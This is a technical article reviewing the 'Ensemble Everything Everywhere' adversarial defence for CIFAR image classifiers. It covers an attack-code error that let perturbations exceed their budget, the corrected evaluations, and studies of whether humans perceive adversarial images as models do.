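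Fort and Lakshminarayanan started with a ResNet-152 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, then trained it further on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for a few passes through the data. The learning rate had to be very small, because at higher rates the network still reached good clean accuracy but scored much worse under attack.

The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. For each one, Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear probe, a single extra layer that predicts the image's class from the intermediate layer's output. When they attacked the final prediction at 8/255, most of the probes still predicted the correct class, and the probability of the attack's target class rose only in the last few layers. If an attack makes the network label a dog as a car, the features halfway through the network still resemble a dog's.

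When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked one probe directly, its accuracy fell to zero, but probes in distant layers were barely affected. Attacks on early, middle and late layers each did most of their damage in nearby layers. They concluded that combining the layers' predictions would make the model harder to fool. The experiment supports that only for an attacker who ignores most of the layers. Every probe they attacked was fragile on its own, and they had not yet tried to fool all the probes with one perturbation.

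### CrossMax on a small table of logits

Averaging logits is the usual way to combine several predictions, but it lets one badly fooled layer with an extreme logit override the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea for their alternative, CrossMax, from Vickrey auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a very high bid has a limited effect on the price.

Let $z_{nc}$ be the logit that layer $n$ gives to class $c$. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest logit from all its logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining value from that class's values in every layer, and takes the median:

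$$\hat z_{nc} = z_{nc} - \max_j z_{nj}, \qquad Y_c = \underset{n}{\mathrm{median}}\,\big(\hat z_{nc} - \max_m \hat z_{mc}\big).$$

The class with the highest $Y_c$ wins. In the invented example below, an attack on a picture of a cat has fooled only the last layer. Each cell lists the values for cat, dog and frog.

| Layer | Logits | Minus the layer's highest | Minus each class's highest |
|---|---|---|---|
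| Early | 4, 2, 1 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, −2, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 3, 0 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, −2, −2 |
| Last | 1, 12, 2 | −11, 0, −10 | −11, 0, −7 |

The average logits are 3.3 for cat, 5.7 for dog and 1.0 for frog, so averaging would give "dog". The medians in the last column are 0, −2 and −2, so CrossMax outputs "cat".

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the median to combine separate networks of similar quality. To combine the layers of one network into what they call a self-ensemble, they used the third-highest value instead, because early layers are less accurate than late ones.

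### The scores and the pictures

Their strongest model combined three self-ensembles from separate training runs. They tested it with the version of AutoAttack for randomised models and reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 for perturbations of up to 8/255. The CIFAR-10 score would have ranked third on RobustBench, and the CIFAR-100 score was more than five points above the record at the time, 42.67%. Adding a little adversarial training with one-step attacks raised the scores to about 78% and 51%.

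These results were remarkable for how little computation they required. In *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, a post from August 2024, Fort wrote that the defence took 100 to 1,000 times less computation than adversarial training, which he regards as patching mistakes one at a time.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe adversarial accuracy as the network's accuracy when the attacked images are fed back into it. The published table also lists lower figures for the two attacks in this version of AutoAttack, which are apparently AutoAttack's own running count of the images the network still classifies correctly.

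| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Count after both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-resolution network alone | 89.17% | 41.44% | 21.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | Self-ensemble | 87.14% | 53.12% | 43.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Three self-ensembles | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | Multi-resolution network alone | 65.70% | 25.00% | 13.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | Self-ensemble | 65.71% | 46.29% | 30.08% |
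| CIFAR-100 | Three self-ensembles | 67.71% | 48.16% | 37.32% |

The gap probably comes from the model's randomness, because an image that fools the model under one draw of noise may get the right label under the next. Both figures are defensible for a random model, but they lead to different conclusions. On CIFAR-100, the final count of 37.32% is below the record the defence was supposed to have beaten. A gap this wide also means that many of AutoAttack's successful images fool the model only under some draws of noise.

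The sample was also small. The 71.88% on CIFAR-10 is 92 of 128 images, so the margin of error is about eight points either way.

The images made this defence more convincing than the many earlier ones that had good AutoAttack scores and were later broken. Besides the pictures described earlier, in which pears became apples and clouds became mountains, Fort and Lakshminarayanan showed six CIFAR-100 images that had fooled their strongest model. A crab whose body resembled a mushroom cap had gained something like a stalk, and the model's prediction went from 90% "crab" to 40% "mushroom". A blurry stingray had acquired shading that made it look like a mouse, and the model classified it as a shrew. A skyscraper had taken on a tree-like texture.

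Pictures of successful attacks show only the adversarial examples that the attack found. If masking hides the noise-like ones from AutoAttack, it will find only the recognisable ones, and these will look like the model's typical mistakes even if they aren't. If they were typical, the model would be classifying images roughly as people do, and there would be little left to fix.

### The first re-evaluation

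Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented the defence in December 2024 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. By then it seemed to be broken. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), a short paper by Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had appeared on 22 November. It reported that an adaptive attack at 8/255 cut robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100.

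Fort tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which recorded the size of the perturbation throughout, and got inconsistent results. He then read the original code in the researchers' private repository and found the error responsible. Zhang confirmed it by email on 10 December, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documents the error.

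The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds, each picking up where the last had stopped. That is a legitimate way to search, provided that every round limits the change from the original image. The code instead measured the change from the image at the start of the round. Write $x_0$ for the original and $x_r$ for the image after round $r$. Each round kept $\|x_r - x_{r-1}\|_\infty$ within the budget $\varepsilon$, but after $n$ rounds this guarantees only that

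$$\|x_n - x_0\|_\infty \;\le\; \sum_{r=1}^{n}\|x_r - x_{r-1}\|_\infty \;\le\; n\varepsilon.$$

If a pixel starts at 90 and the budget is eight levels, the first round may move it to 98. The next round treats 98 as the original value and may move it to 106, and after 20 rounds it could be 250. The projection enforces the budget at every step, but it measures the change from the previous round's image instead of the original.

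Fort reran the code and measured the total change after each of the first four rounds:

| Round | Limit on the change within the round | Largest possible change from the original | Measured change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| 2 | 8/255 | 16/255 | about 15.8/255 |
| 3 | 8/255 | 24/255 | about 23.6/255 |
| 4 | 8/255 | 32/255 | about 30.5/255 |
| 20 | 8/255 | 160/255 | not given |

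The measurements are slightly below the maximum because a pixel reaches that maximum only if every round moves the pixel the full distance in the same direction.

By the 16th round, the attack could change every pixel value by 128 levels, enough to turn any image plain grey. No classifier can then keep more than 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 or 1% on CIFAR-100, by the grey-image argument. The published accuracies were 4% and 1%. An attack that used all its rounds well could have reduced even a perfect classifier to these figures, so they are almost no evidence about robustness at 8/255. Some images were presumably misclassified in the first round, when the perturbation was still valid, but they were not reported separately.

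### What the image and the log reveal

Fort's note shows one of the attacked images, changed by about 83/255, beside one changed by the permitted 8/255. Coarse noise covers the first, and anyone who looked at it would doubt that the attack had stayed within 8/255. That image must have come from the 11th round or later, since ten rounds can't change a pixel by more than 80/255.

Smaller overruns are harder to spot by looking at the images. After two rounds the change is only twice the permitted size, 16 levels instead of eight, and few people could see the difference, especially in a busy photograph. The usual magnified picture of the perturbation doesn't help either. At the magnification of 15 in the four-pixel example, eight levels already fill almost the whole range from black to white, so a perturbation of 30 levels looks almost the same, with extremes only very slightly blacker and whiter.

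Logging the perturbation's size relative to the original image would have exposed the error in the second round. The size relative to the attack's own reference image would have been 8/255 twenty times in a row. It is easy to log the wrong one because the PGD function's variable for the original image held whatever image the function was given. Fort found the fault by keeping a separate record.

### Smoothing a spiky loss surface

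The corrected paper appeared in February 2025 under a new title, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Zhang and colleagues still concluded that the model's randomness and its way of combining predictions both mask gradients.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes. Each run of the model adds new noise, so nearly identical images can have very different losses. The gradient at one point therefore depends on that draw of noise as much as on the image. When they averaged over many draws, using EoT, the surface became much smoother.

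A rough calculation shows how much averaging can help PGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose the random part of an entry is normally distributed and ten times as large as the useful part. A single gradient then has the right sign 54% of the time. In a linear model, wrong signs cancel right ones, so each step makes only 8% of the progress it would make with every sign correct. Averaging 20 gradients raises the share of correct signs to 67% and progress to about 35%. With 100 gradients, the share is 84% and progress is 68%. The ratio of ten is made up, but noise with a standard deviation of 51 levels could plausibly obscure the effect of an eight-level change.

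The original evaluation's 60% score on the planted-example test, far below the pass mark, points the same way.

### Why the attack worked better without CrossMax

Averaging deals with the noise but not with CrossMax. Zhang and colleagues also removed CrossMax while computing the perturbation, then tested the resulting images on the complete defence. This is in effect a transfer attack from a simplified copy of the model. Removing CrossMax made the attack considerably stronger.

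The formula for CrossMax suggests why. The highest value for a class is the same number for every layer, so it can come outside the median:

$$Y_c = \underset{n}{\mathrm{median}}\;\hat z_{nc} \;-\; \max_n \hat z_{nc}.$$

A class therefore scores well if its median layer is close to its most favourable layer. The score depends on how closely the layers agree, whether or not they favour the class.

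Consider a picture of a cat before any attack, with only two classes.

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Dog's logit minus cat's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Middle | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Last | 9 | 1 | −8 |

All three layers choose "cat", so the CrossMax score for "cat" is exactly 0. It stays at 0 as long as two of the three layers choose "cat", so its gradient is zero. The score for "dog" is $-3 - (-2) = -1$, and the attack can use only the gradient of this score.

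The attack can raise the score for "dog" by raising the middle layer's output for "dog", which is progress, or by lowering the early layer's, which is a setback. The gradient does both at once and doesn't depend on the last layer. When the early and middle layers meet at, say, −2.5, the score for "dog" reaches 0 and ties with "cat". The cross-entropy loss has by then risen from 0.31 to 0.69, so the attack appears to be working. If the middle layer then overtakes the early one, the two swap roles and the gradient reverses. The loss therefore has a sharp ridge where the two layers are equal, and PGD can step back and forth across it without ever bringing both layers closer to "dog".

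With a plain average in place of CrossMax, the gradient pushes all three layers towards "dog". Suppose it shifts each difference by four, to +2, +1 and −4. Two of the three layers now predict "dog". CrossMax gives "dog" a score of 0 and "cat" a score of −1, so the full defence gives the wrong answer. The plain average is still higher for "cat", by a third of a logit. An attack on the simplified model can therefore defeat the full model before it defeats the simplified one.

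The real defence has more layers, more classes and noise, so this example is only part of the explanation. But Fort and Lakshminarayanan's tests fit this explanation. They combined ten ordinary networks using different parts of CrossMax and attacked each combination at 4/255. Robust accuracy was 4% with neither subtraction and stayed at 4% when they subtracted only each network's highest logit. It rose to 22% when they also subtracted each class's highest value, the step that creates the ridge.

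In *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, which is undated public code, Keller Jordan tested this part of the defence by itself. Jordan trained ten networks and combined them once with CrossMax and once with a standard average. The test used no multi-resolution copies or intermediate layers. The table shows accuracy under 100 steps of PGD.

| Ensemble under test | Images made on the CrossMax ensemble | Images made on the standard ensemble |
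|---|---|---|
| CrossMax | 77.8% | 2.2% |
| Standard | 78.4% | 2.4% |

Images made on the CrossMax ensemble barely affected the standard ensemble, which has no defence, so PGD had failed to find harmful perturbations. Images made on the standard ensemble broke both ensembles. The RL network showed the same pattern. Jordan suspects that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported much lower accuracy for a similar ensemble because they used a stronger attack than PGD, which got past some of the masking.

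Fort and Lakshminarayanan had looked for masking too. On CIFAR-100, they took a self-ensemble with some adversarial training and used an average in place of the rule that picks one of the highest values. Robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%, and they reasoned that it would have fallen much further if the rule had been masking gradients. However, they attacked each variant directly, and every variant still contained the noise. Even a plain average with neither subtraction still had 40.62% robust accuracy. It would have been more revealing to test the full model on the images that fooled the plain average.

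### The corrected figures

With valid perturbations, Zhang and colleagues reduced robust accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. These figures count an image as robust only if two attacks both fail on it. The CIFAR-100 figure was 1% before the correction, so the original error mattered, but the defence still lost most of its claimed accuracy.

It is odd that the score is higher on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, because CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and robust models normally score far lower on it. Unless the CIFAR-100 model is better for some reason, the attack may have been less effective against it, and a stronger attack could lower its score further.

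Some of the perturbations that succeeded within the 8/255 budget were recognisable and others were not, which is a problem for the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis. The multi-resolution model does produce perturbations that look like the target class, as its designers said, but it also has adversarial examples that look like nothing in particular, and AutoAttack had missed most of them. An earlier model, ME-Net, also combined recognisable perturbations with low robustness.

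### Fort's figure and the models tested

Fort did not defend the original scores. In January 2025 he ran his own adaptive attacks within 8/255 and reported robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, a figure he called preliminary. He doesn't state in his note how many images he used or how the attacks worked.

Apart from the budget, Fort's main objection was to the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues had attacked a version based on a public notebook that Fort describes as a quick demonstration. Fort used a self-ensemble built on all 54 layers of the ResNet-152, which he considers significantly stronger. His objection is fair if the claim is that the defence was broken as published, since larger combinations had the highest published scores. It is a weaker answer to the charge of gradient masking, because the single self-ensemble in the original paper had scored 46.29% on CIFAR-100, and if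 Fort's model was similar, his own attack may have removed more than half of that.

| Evaluation | Model | Largest change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024 | Three self-ensembles | 8/255 | 71.88% | 48.16% |
| Zhang and colleagues, November 2024 | Demonstration version | Up to 160/255 | 4% | 1% |
| Fort, January 2025 | 54-layer self-ensemble | 8/255 | Not reported | Above 20% |
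| Zhang and colleagues, February 2025 | Not Fort's 54-layer model | 8/255 | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The two sides agree more than they appear to. Both accept that the November figures came from invalid perturbations, and both found that adaptive attacks within the budget do much more damage than AutoAttack did. In both sets of results, the defence keeps some accuracy, where an ordinary network would have none. Their CIFAR-100 results, 13.6% and more than 20%, don't contradict each other because they come from different models and different attacks.

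Fort calls the remaining robustness "non-trivial", which is reasonable if his figure holds. But both figures are upper bounds, and neither comes with a proof. Even 20% is less than half of what the best adversarially trained models keep on CIFAR-100. Running the corrected attack on the 54-layer model and on the combination of three self-ensembles is the obvious way to settle the matter, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

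Fort also argues that some of the remaining successful attacks shouldn't count against the model. In a lecture he showed two images that had fooled it at 8/255, and the audience mostly chose the same wrong labels. If that happened often, a robust accuracy of 20% would understate how well the model agrees with people.

The closest thing to an independent evaluation of the self-ensemble is a master's thesis from January 2025, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (Jabary, 2025). Jabary used the designers' public code to attack the model on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, hoping to confirm "zero-cost robustness", meaning robustness without adversarial training, but concluded that the defence does not provide it. One-step attacks reduced accuracy to around 25%, and PGD attacks on the final or intermediate layers reduced it nearly to zero.

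After extra training, accuracy fell only slightly under the same attacks. Jabary calls this "natural training", but the graphs label it adversarial training, so the result supports that older method more than the new architecture.

Jabary also found that attacks on the ensemble itself were generally ineffective, and treated this as a strength of the defence. It looks more like gradient masking, because an attacker who can follow the gradient of the whole model should do at least as well as one who targets a single layer. The thesis used plain one-step attacks and PGD, along with masks of coloured shapes, so its better results for the model with extra training may also be too high.

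### Checking saved images with a separate script

After the correction, Zhang and colleagues advised evaluators to save the attacked images and check them with a separate script. The script has to be separate because an attack and its built-in checks can share a mistake. In the November code, a check inside the PGD function would have passed every image.

A minimal script could work as follows:

1. Load the original images and labels from the dataset, not from anything the attack has stored.
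2. Load the saved images and confirm that each one lines up with its original.
3. Compute the largest change to any pixel value in each image, and reject the image if it exceeds the budget by more than a tiny margin for rounding.
4. Reject any image with a pixel value outside the legal range.
5. Run the complete defence on the images that remain, with CrossMax and the noise switched on, and count the wrong labels.

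For a random model, the last step again needs several runs per image. The evaluator should choose a rule in advance, such as counting an image as broken only if the model's most frequent answer over 20 runs is wrong. Different rules probably explain part of the gap in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's table between the accuracy on attacked images and AutoAttack's own count.

The images need a lossless format, because JPEG compression changes pixel values and can push an image over the budget or undo the attack. Rounding to whole levels can't push an image over a budget of eight levels, because the original values are whole numbers too. It can still make a marginally successful attack fail, so the script should classify the rounded images, not the unrounded ones.

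An uncompressed CIFAR image takes up 3,072 bytes, so attacked versions of all 10,000 test images fit in about 31 megabytes. If the November paper had included such a file, Fort could have found the overrun by subtracting one set of images from another, without rewriting the attack or reading private code. Readers would not need to trust the attack either, because any image that passes the script is an adversarial example, however the evaluator found it. There is no equivalent file for the images whose labels the attack failed to change, because a failed attack leaves nothing to verify.

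## Whether people see what the attacked model sees

A script can confirm that a saved image stays within the budget and fools the model, but only people can judge whether it still shows the original object. If it doesn't, the attack is invalid. At 8/255, invalid attacks seem to be rare for ordinary models but are common enough for the most robust ones to lower their benchmark scores by several points.

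### A demonstration with two images

In November 2024, Fort showed an audience at EPFL, a Swiss university, two images that had fooled his multi-resolution model at 8/255, along with a short list of labels. The model had labelled a house as a road and a stretch of sea as a mountain, and most of the audience chose the same wrong labels. Fort writes that successful attacks on this model "not infrequently" fool people in the same way, but he gives no rate.

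Two images can't establish how often successful attacks change what people see. Even if Fort had picked them at random, the true rate could be only 22%, which would still produce two such images about 5% of the time (0.22²). A speaker is more likely to pick striking examples. Fort also doesn't report how many people answered, how long they looked or whether they would have recognised the photographs before the attack.

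The short list of labels is also a problem, because agreement depends on which labels are on it. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, tested this with ten "fooling images", patterns made from scratch that a network labels with more than 99% confidence. Two groups of 100 people chose among four labels for each image, one of them the network's. People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when those labels shared the pattern's visible features, compared with 25% for guessing. For example, the network labelled an image containing a glowing orange curve a volcano, which is an easy choice among random objects but a harder one when the alternatives are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

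Agreement also depended on the choice of images. In a second experiment, agreement was well above chance for the patterns that best resembled each class and below chance for those that resembled it least.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) had reached the more favourable conclusion that people can anticipate how machines will label such images. In one of their experiments, about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. But participants chose from 48 labels for each of 48 images, so two matches were enough to beat chance. When Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that average agreement was about 10% and that none of the 335 participants matched the network on even half the images. The agreement is real but weak, and reporting that most of an audience agreed with the network can easily make it look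 strong.

### Brief glimpses and forced choices

Controlled experiments compare each attacked image with an equally distorted control. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed photographs to 38 people for 63 milliseconds each (71 in some sessions), followed by flickering patterns that interrupt visual processing. Participants chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Elsayed and colleagues designed the perturbations to favour the wrong label, changing each pixel value by up to 32/255 of its range, four times the usual limit. To make the perturbations more likely to affect people, they attacked ten ordinary networks at once, through a layer that imitates the blur of peripheral vision.

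The control was the same perturbation turned upside down. It has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the photograph, and it changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers from two networks kept aside for testing. If perturbations only made photographs harder to read, both versions should cause equally many mistakes. People made more mistakes with the upright version, though not every participant did. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants did worse with it.

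In another condition, both labels were wrong. Participants might see an aeroplane altered by 40 levels towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the attack's target more than half the time, so the perturbation gave people some usable information about the target class.

With no time limit, people generally still saw the original object, so Elsayed and colleagues say that they fooled their viewers and did not change the true class. Their standard for the true class is what a person sees when they can look for as long as they like, since nobody could be fooled if every glance counted as correct. The same standard suits a robustness test, so a mistake someone makes after seeing an image for 63 milliseconds doesn't make an attack invalid.

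In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit and used smaller budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. In three experiments, each with about 390 people, participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one of these, someone might see two versions of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards another class, and have to pick the more cat-like one. The paper also describes a brief-viewing experiment whose participant numbers match the 2018 study exactly, so it is probably the same data.

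At a budget of two levels, people picked the version that the attack had pushed towards the class in question 52% of the time. A network that had played no part in making the images did so 85.3% of the time. Suppose that a share $q$ of answers reflects a real perception and the rest are guesses. The expected score is then

$$0.5 + \frac{q}{2},$$

so 52% corresponds to $q = 4\%$ and 85.3% to $q = 71\%$. The effect on people is reliable, since it appeared in all three experiments and grew with the budget, but it is tiny.

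It also doesn't mean that anyone mistook an omelette for a cat, since participants made few errors when they classified single images, even at 16 levels. In another test, 50 people with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs made errors on 13.5% of attacked images and 8.9% of controls. The perturbations were apparently 32 levels, as in the brief-viewing experiment. So in most cases, perturbations several times larger than the usual budget didn't change which class people saw.

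A viewer can notice a perturbation without seeing a different class. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which attacks models that answer questions about images, includes a user study. Ten groups of participants sorted 50 images into "perturbed" and "clean", and flagged 27.4% of the attacked images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. Some of those flags were presumably guesses. Even a viewer who clearly sees speckle on a photograph of a house may have no doubt that it is a house, in which case the attack is valid.

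### Attacked images that people misread

Attacks on robust models are more likely to be invalid, because their perturbations often contain recognisable features of another class. The best evidence comes from the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack used to fool the record-holding model at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their own team classify every image, choosing from the ten labels with no time limit and marking their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 was a fourth rater.

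The three people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 44% of the time. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images, about 28% of the successful attacks, were invalid.

They distinguish two kinds of invalid image. Ambiguous images, 61% of the total, show no clear object. In the remaining 39%, which they call deceptive, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. For example, a cat had become a bird and a horse had become a dog. There are about 280 deceptive images, nearly 3% of the CIFAR-10 test set. An attack within 8/255 can therefore change the class that people see, but on this evidence it clearly does so for only a small share of images.

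Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would average 90.46% on the full set of attacked images, assuming they would correctly classify every image that the model did. No model should be expected to reach 100% on this benchmark, but 90.46% isn't a firm ceiling, since three raters from one team are a very small sample.

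The count of 727 could be too high or too low. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, which implies that they also misread more than a tenth of the clean versions. Under the rule, some images that were already unclear are therefore counted as made unclear by the attack. But an image also counts as valid if one person confidently recognised it, even if the other two saw something else.

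The share of invalid attacks also depends on the model, so it may differ for other defences. If 28% of the successful attacks on Fort's model were invalid too, excluding them would raise the model's preliminary robust accuracy from 20% to only about 26%.

### When the true class changes and the model's answer does not

Removing only images that the model got wrong can only raise its score. A complete check would also look at the images it apparently got right, because a perturbation may change the true class without changing the model's answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call these invariance-based adversarial examples. If $f$ is the model and $O$ gives the label people would choose, then an altered image $x^*$ is one when

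$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \ne O(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon,$$

provided that people still see some definite class in it.

Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes people see the image $x$ as a different class. A model that gives the same answer for every image within a budget larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ must be wrong about at least one of them. Suppose a change of six levels is enough to make people see a blurry cat as a dog. A model that answers "cat" for every change of up to eight levels counts as robust on this image, but it is wrong about the changed image that people see as a dog.

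A smaller budget avoids this error but can miss real failures. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, an $\ell_2$ change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird easy to recognise. A budget that excludes the pineapple also excludes the noise, so the model may fail on the noisy bird without the test revealing it. Changing the distance measure is not an easy fix. A measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would itself solve the classification task, because one could label any new image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

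The researchers tested the idea on handwritten digits. An automated attack searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within the perturbation budget. The researchers also altered digits by hand. A change counted as successful if more than 70% of a human panel agreed on a new label.

| Largest pixel change (scale of 0 to 1) | Success of automated attack | Success of changes made by hand |
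|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then gave the images with changes of up to 0.4 to a model proven to keep its correct answer under any change of that size for 87% of test digits. The model agreed with people on 60% of the automated examples and only 12% of those made by hand. The proof is sound, but it guarantees the original label even on images that people would now label differently. Among the models they tested, the more robust ones disagreed with people more often.

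A pixel change of 0.4 is 102 levels, far more than the 8/255 used on CIFAR-10, so the problem should be much smaller there, though it may still occur. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like something between a horse and a dog after ten steps of PGD, the attack used in training. Adversarial training teaches the model to label such an image "horse". *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies much larger changes that don't alter a model's label, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations helps with them.

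### Using robust models to change what people see

If robust models use the same features as people, a perturbation that moves a robust model from "dog" to "bird" should move people too. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested this with 119 people recruited online. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose from nine animal categories. The perturbations changed photographs of 224 by 224 pixels by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 30, or about 20 levels per colour value if the change is spread evenly.

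At the full budget, untargeted attacks on an adversarially trained network stopped people from choosing the original category about 90% of the time. Targeted attacks led them to choose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Perturbations from an ordinary network of the same design had almost no effect, and blending in a real photograph of the target category, up to the same budget, also had almost none. Changing the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on a very brief glimpse.

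Gaziv and colleagues avoided the main weaknesses of the lecture demonstration by choosing the photographs at random, offering every category each time and including perturbations that should not work. Their results are strong evidence that robust networks have learned some of the features people rely on.

People were still harder to fool than the models. Fooling people took a perturbation about twice as large as fooling a second robust network that had not been used to make the images. The method also tests only perturbations generated using a robust network, so it misses any feature that the network uses but people ignore, unless an attack happens to exploit it.

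The results also bear on the usual ImageNet benchmark. A change of 4/255 to every colour value has an $\ell_2$ size of

$$\frac{4}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 6.1.$$

Even the most effective of their networks needed a budget of about 9 before people chose the target category more than 10% of the time. Attacks at 4/255 should therefore rarely make people see an object from one of these nine categories as the target category, though they might more often make the object unclear. The result also may not hold for ImageNet, where many of the thousand classes are much more alike than a dog and a bird.

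### Images that robust models disagree about

Reznik and colleagues looked for images that two robust models confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "container ship", and then asked people which model was right. They used the four adversarially trained ImageNet models mentioned earlier, which keep between 42% and 62% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. They searched through pictures made by an image generator instead of altering photographs. The search used only the models' outputs, so gradient masking could not affect it.

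The result was 1,008 images covering all six pairs of models and eight classes. The images had no perturbation budget, because there was no original photograph to measure a change from. Sixty people judged 168 images each, so every image received ten judgements. They chose between the two disputed labels for each image, with no time limit, and rated their confidence.

The table gives the share of individual human answers that each kind of prediction matched.

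| Prediction | Images | Agreement with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four models | Made to split that model from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Each of the four models | Made to split two of the other models | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust models | All 1,008 | 67.3% on average |
| One other participant | Images both had judged | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other nine participants | All 1,008 | 85.9% |

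The first row looks damning, since guessing between two labels would give 50%. Confusing images don't explain it, because on the images used to test each model, a person's answer matched the majority of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the four models matched them only 45% to 55% of the time.

But selecting images for disagreement makes this a very harsh test. The two models always give opposite answers, so a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other. Each model appears in the same number of images, so the average over the four models has to be 50%, however good they are. Suppose two models each agree with people on 99 of 100 ordinary images and make different mistakes. They disagree with each other on only two images, and each agrees with people on one of those, so their agreement with people is 99% overall but 50% on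 the disputed images.

All four models scored about the same. If one had human-like categories, people's answers would have matched its predictions in most of its disagreements with the other models, and the others would have scored below 50%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this with a simulation in which people's answers followed one model's predictions. That model scored 85.5% to 87.9%, so the test could have identified a human-like model if there had been one among the four.

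The 17 further models give a fairer picture because nobody chose the images to expose them. They agreed with individual people 14 points less often than people agreed with each other. The selection of images still affects this result, since images that divide two robust models are probably hard for other robust models too, so agreement on ordinary photographs should be higher. More robust models did not agree with people more often, though with only 17 models, the study could have missed a modest link. The study included no ordinary models, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training brings a model's categories closer to people's or moves them further away.

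These findings are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues, because adversarial training controls a model's answers only near training photographs, while the generated images can lie far from any photograph. A robust model can be sensitive to the same small changes to a picture of a dog as people are and still separate "lion" from "container ship" differently than people do.

### How much of image space a model assigns to one class

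Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a paper from March 2026, compare models with people without testing any people. For each class, they consider all the images to which a model gives that class a probability above 90%. They sample this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability is high enough. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary, using the participation ratio

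$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along direction $j$. If the images vary equally in three directions, $d$ is 3. If they vary in two directions with variances of 9 and 1, $d$ is only 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one of them.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, $d$ was about 3,060 for each class, out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of a class, which stand in for what people recognise, it was about 10. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that the mismatch explains adversarial examples, because if the set of images classified as "cat" extends in nearly every direction, some of them will lie close to any photograph of a dog.

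Across 18 networks, the dimension $d$ fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust ones. Most samples looked like noise, and the exceptions came from the lowest-dimensional classes in the more robust networks. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from classes with dimensions of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43% robust accuracy had dimensions of about 1,400 to 3,000 and produced nothing recognisable.

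The link between dimension and robustness may come partly from how the researchers collected the samples. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. An ordinary network needs only a tiny change before it confidently labels noise as a cat, so its samples are still almost pure noise and $d$ stays near the maximum. A robust network needs a larger change, which gives the samples more shared structure and lowers $d$. So $d$ may partly measure how large a change the attack needs.

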